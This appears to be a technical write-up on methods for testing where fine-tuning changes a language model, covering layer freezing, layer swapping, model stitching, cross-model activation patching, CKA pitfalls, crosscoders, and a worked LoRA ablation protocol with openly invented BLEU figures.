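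Freezing experiments can miss changes that a model uses in ordinary training, as the results for layers 8–14 also show. When a group of layers is frozen, other layers may learn to compensate, so the model can still do well.

Researchers can also freeze individual components. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task tended to damage performance on a different kind of task, especially when the same components were important for both. They repeated the fine-tuning with these shared components frozen, for nine combinations of model and tasks. In every case, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. But freezing any components leaves fewer weights to change, which could by itself reduce the damage. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the improvement is specific to the shared ones.

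### Swapping layers between specialists

If two specialists have the same parent model, a researcher can replace some of one's layers with the corresponding layers of the other. This tests whether an ability transfers with those layers, which a similarity score can't show.

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, used this method to improve mathematics in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics word problems in English to make a mathematics specialist. They made language specialists by separately fine-tuning the same model on general instructions in each of Swahili, Bengali, Telugu and Japanese. Each training set had about 30,000 to 40,000 examples.

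The layers to swap were chosen by measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the weights. In the language specialists, attention weights changed most in the first and last few layers. In the mathematics specialists, the first 16 of the 32 layers hardly changed.

The researchers then returned the first five and last two layers of the mathematics specialists to their original weights, and performance on mathematics did not drop. When they instead kept only the largest weight changes, regardless of layer, they had to keep more than 70–80% of the changes to preserve the improvement. The location of a change was therefore a better guide than its size to whether they could remove it.

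Finally, they replaced the outer layers with those of a language specialist. The combined models did 10% better on average than the separate specialists and other merging methods on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. In Swahili, the combined models also did better than models fine-tuned on a mixture of Swahili and mathematics data.

This experiment supports a rough division between outer layers for language and middle layers for mathematics. It doesn't establish exact boundaries, because the method worked about equally well with three to five layers swapped at the bottom and zero to two at the top. It also leaves about 25 layers from the mathematics specialist in place, so it can't show which of those layers the mathematics depends on. Swapping in five middle layers from the language specialist would help narrow this down.

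Swapping worked here but not in the French medical models, and the amount of training is a likely reason. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that their specialists trained only briefly, so the hidden states probably remained compatible. They found no significant benefit from adding a buffer of averaged layers between the two specialists' layers, but suspect that longer training would make it necessary. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that CKA found the wrong layers, since the two models may have become incompatible.

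### Stitching lower layers to upper layers

For models that don't share a parent, researchers can add a small trainable layer to translate between them. This is called model stitching. A stitched model runs an input through the first $\ell$ layers of model $A$, applies a linear map, and passes the result to the remaining layers of model $B$:

$$\hat y = B_{>\ell}\big(S\,A_{\le \ell}(x) + b\big).$$

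Only $S$ and $b$ are trained. If the stitched model performs about as well as $B$, then $A$'s hidden states contain what $B$'s upper layers need, in a form that a linear map can recover.

Stitching results can disagree with CKA in either direction. A stitching layer can undo a rescaling that lowers CKA, so two models may stitch together well despite a low score. If models $A$ and $B$ share one strong feature but $B$ also depends on a weak one that $A$ lacks, stitching will fail even though CKA is close to 1.

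*Convergence Without Understanding* cites Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak's 2021 work on model stitching as evidence that stitching works in early and middle layers but fails in late ones. That would fit the paper's own CKA scores for language models, which are much higher in the earlier layers. But finding where a particular generalist and specialist diverge still requires stitching those two models at every depth.

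The stitching layer $S$ also needs a control, because it can learn part of the task itself. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $S$ has nearly 17 million weights. A researcher should therefore stitch the lower layers of an untrained model to $B$ and compare the results. If the generalist and the specialist share a parent, it is worth first trying to swap layers directly, without a trained map.

### Patching activations between models

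Cross-model patching replaces a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. A researcher gives the parent and the fine-tuned model the same input, copies the hidden state at one layer of the fine-tuned model into the parent, and runs the parent's remaining layers. If the parent now gets the answer right, the copied state contained what the parent was missing.

A layer profile would not show whether a difference in the hidden states affects the answer, since a small difference may determine it and a large one may not. Patching individual components locates the effect more precisely than patching the whole hidden state. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's ability to keep track of objects in a text. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, fine-tuning can strengthen mechanisms already in the parent model instead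 of building new ones. If so, the layers that do the task may look almost the same before and after fine-tuning.

Patching between independently trained models is harder because their dimensions don't correspond. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks to translate the middle-layer states of one model into those of another. For each question, he checked whether the translated state was closer to the target model's own state for that question than to 19 alternatives. It was 45–50% of the time for three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance.

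He then inserted the translated states into the target model while it generated text from the prompt "Answer:". For each pair of models, he used ten questions with three random seeds and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the original question. As a control, he used the state for a different question.

| Source and target | Translated state matches the question | Generated text matches the question | Control |
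|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

So a state can be accurate enough to identify the question without having the expected effect on the target model's output. This is evidence against inferring influence from similarity, but the one positive result is fragile. Seven of 30 trials succeeded, with a corrected $p$-value of 0.047. The test treats the trials as independent, although three trials share each question, and the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. Even in the successful trials, the output was only loosely related to the question. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", the target model wrote about the area of a triangle.

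The failures are also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B may use information from several token positions, in which case replacing one state would not be enough. Its compressed weights or the choice of layer could also be responsible. Patching is more informative between a generalist and a specialist with a shared parent, because it doesn't require a translation step that could fail.

### Similar representations, different answers

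Models can have very similar hidden states and still answer differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports this for 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In the middle layers, CKA between pairs of models averaged 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where their answers matched. It was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong.

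The number of problems varies between the groups, so small-sample bias could account for some of the gap, and these numbers don't prove that disagreement makes models more similar. The comparison by difficulty is more reliable because the groups are similar in size. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems and 0.830 on the 224 easiest. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

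Average CKA was 0.875 before the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after it. The paper interprets this to mean that models read the problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. However, the late layers also help predict the next token, and these models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence may have little to do with reasoning.

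An intervention gives some support to the idea that shared information may not affect the answer. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness also predicted other models' correctness 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems every model had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set. The models therefore don't depend much on those directions, but they could still share other features they do use.

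The simplest precaution when comparing a generalist and a specialist is to report how often they give the same answer on the inputs used for CKA. Two models that each score 80% could agree on every input or on as few as 60% of them, so average accuracy doesn't show how often they agree.

### Naming what differs with a crosscoder

A crosscoder can help to identify what two models disagree about, by learning one dictionary of features from the hidden states of both. For the same token, let $h^E$ be the generalist's hidden state and $h^C$ the specialist's. The crosscoder turns both into a single list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to reconstruct each hidden state from that list:

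$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^E h^E + W^C h^C + b), \qquad \hat h^E = D^E f + b^E, \quad \hat h^C = D^C f + b^C.$$

ReLU sets negative values to 0. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive for any one token, which makes the active features easier to interpret.

Each feature has a direction in each model, given by its column in $D^E$ or $D^C$. If the column has a large norm in the specialist's dictionary and a norm close to zero in the generalist's, the feature is probably specific to the specialist. A researcher can read the texts that activate it most strongly. In a law-only model, for example, these might all be clauses that let a tenant end a lease early.

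The labels can be wrong because the penalty discourages representing a feature in both models, so training may drop the weaker copy and make a shared feature look like it belongs to only one. The dictionary also misses anything it fails to reconstruct. Even a correctly identified difference may not affect the output, so the researcher should remove the feature from the specialist and check whether the specialist's answers change.

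### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a 32-layer parent model with LoRA to get a generalist and a translation specialist. CKA scores, adjusted for the floor and ceiling, suggest that the generalist becomes specialised for translation in layers 10–15, the same range as the proposed transition layers in Llama 2. The researcher can test this by intervening on those layers.

1. Before running the test, write down what the claim predicts. For example, layers 10–15 should account for at least half of the generalist's improvement in translation, and for more than any other six consecutive layers outside that range.
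2. Switch off the LoRA corrections in layers 10–15. Each weight matrix there goes back from $W + BA$ to the parent's $W$, while the other layers keep their corrections. Measure translation quality on new text.
3. Do the same for the 16 ranges of six consecutive layers that don't overlap with layers 10–15. This requires no further training.
4. Calculate the share of the improvement that each range $R$ accounts for:
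$$g_R = \frac{A_E - A_{E \setminus R}}{A_E - A_P},$$
where $A_E$ is the generalist's score, $A_P$ is the parent's, and $A_{E\setminus R}$ is the generalist's score without the corrections in $R$.
5. Repeat the test on an unrelated task, such as sentiment, and with generalists trained from other seeds.

The following BLEU scores are invented. The parent scores 10 and the generalist scores 30.

| Layers without corrections | BLEU if the claim holds | Share lost | BLEU if the claim fails | Share lost |
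|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 | 27 | 15% | 18 | 60% |
| 10–15 | 14 | 80% | 24 | 30% |
| 16–21 | 25 | 25% | 23 | 35% |
| 22–27 | 28 | 10% | 22 | 40% |

The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because layers can depend on each other or do the same work. Removing any corrections also gives the layers above unfamiliar inputs, so a large loss from one range is hard to interpret until the researcher compares it with the losses from other ranges. Reporting the size of the corrections in each range also helps, since removing a larger change may do more damage whichever layers it is in.

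If layers 10–15 pass, the researcher can train another generalist without LoRA corrections in those layers. A large drop in translation quality would mean that training needed to change those layers. If quality stays the same, other layers can learn to compensate, and the claim about layers 10–15 holds only for the original model.

The claim is wrong if another range accounts for at least as much of the improvement as layers 10–15 across seeds. It is also wrong if no range accounts for much, because translation then doesn't depend on any single group of layers. If removing the corrections in layers 10–15 hurts sentiment as much as translation, those layers matter for following instructions in general, and the researcher should drop the claim that they specialise in translation.
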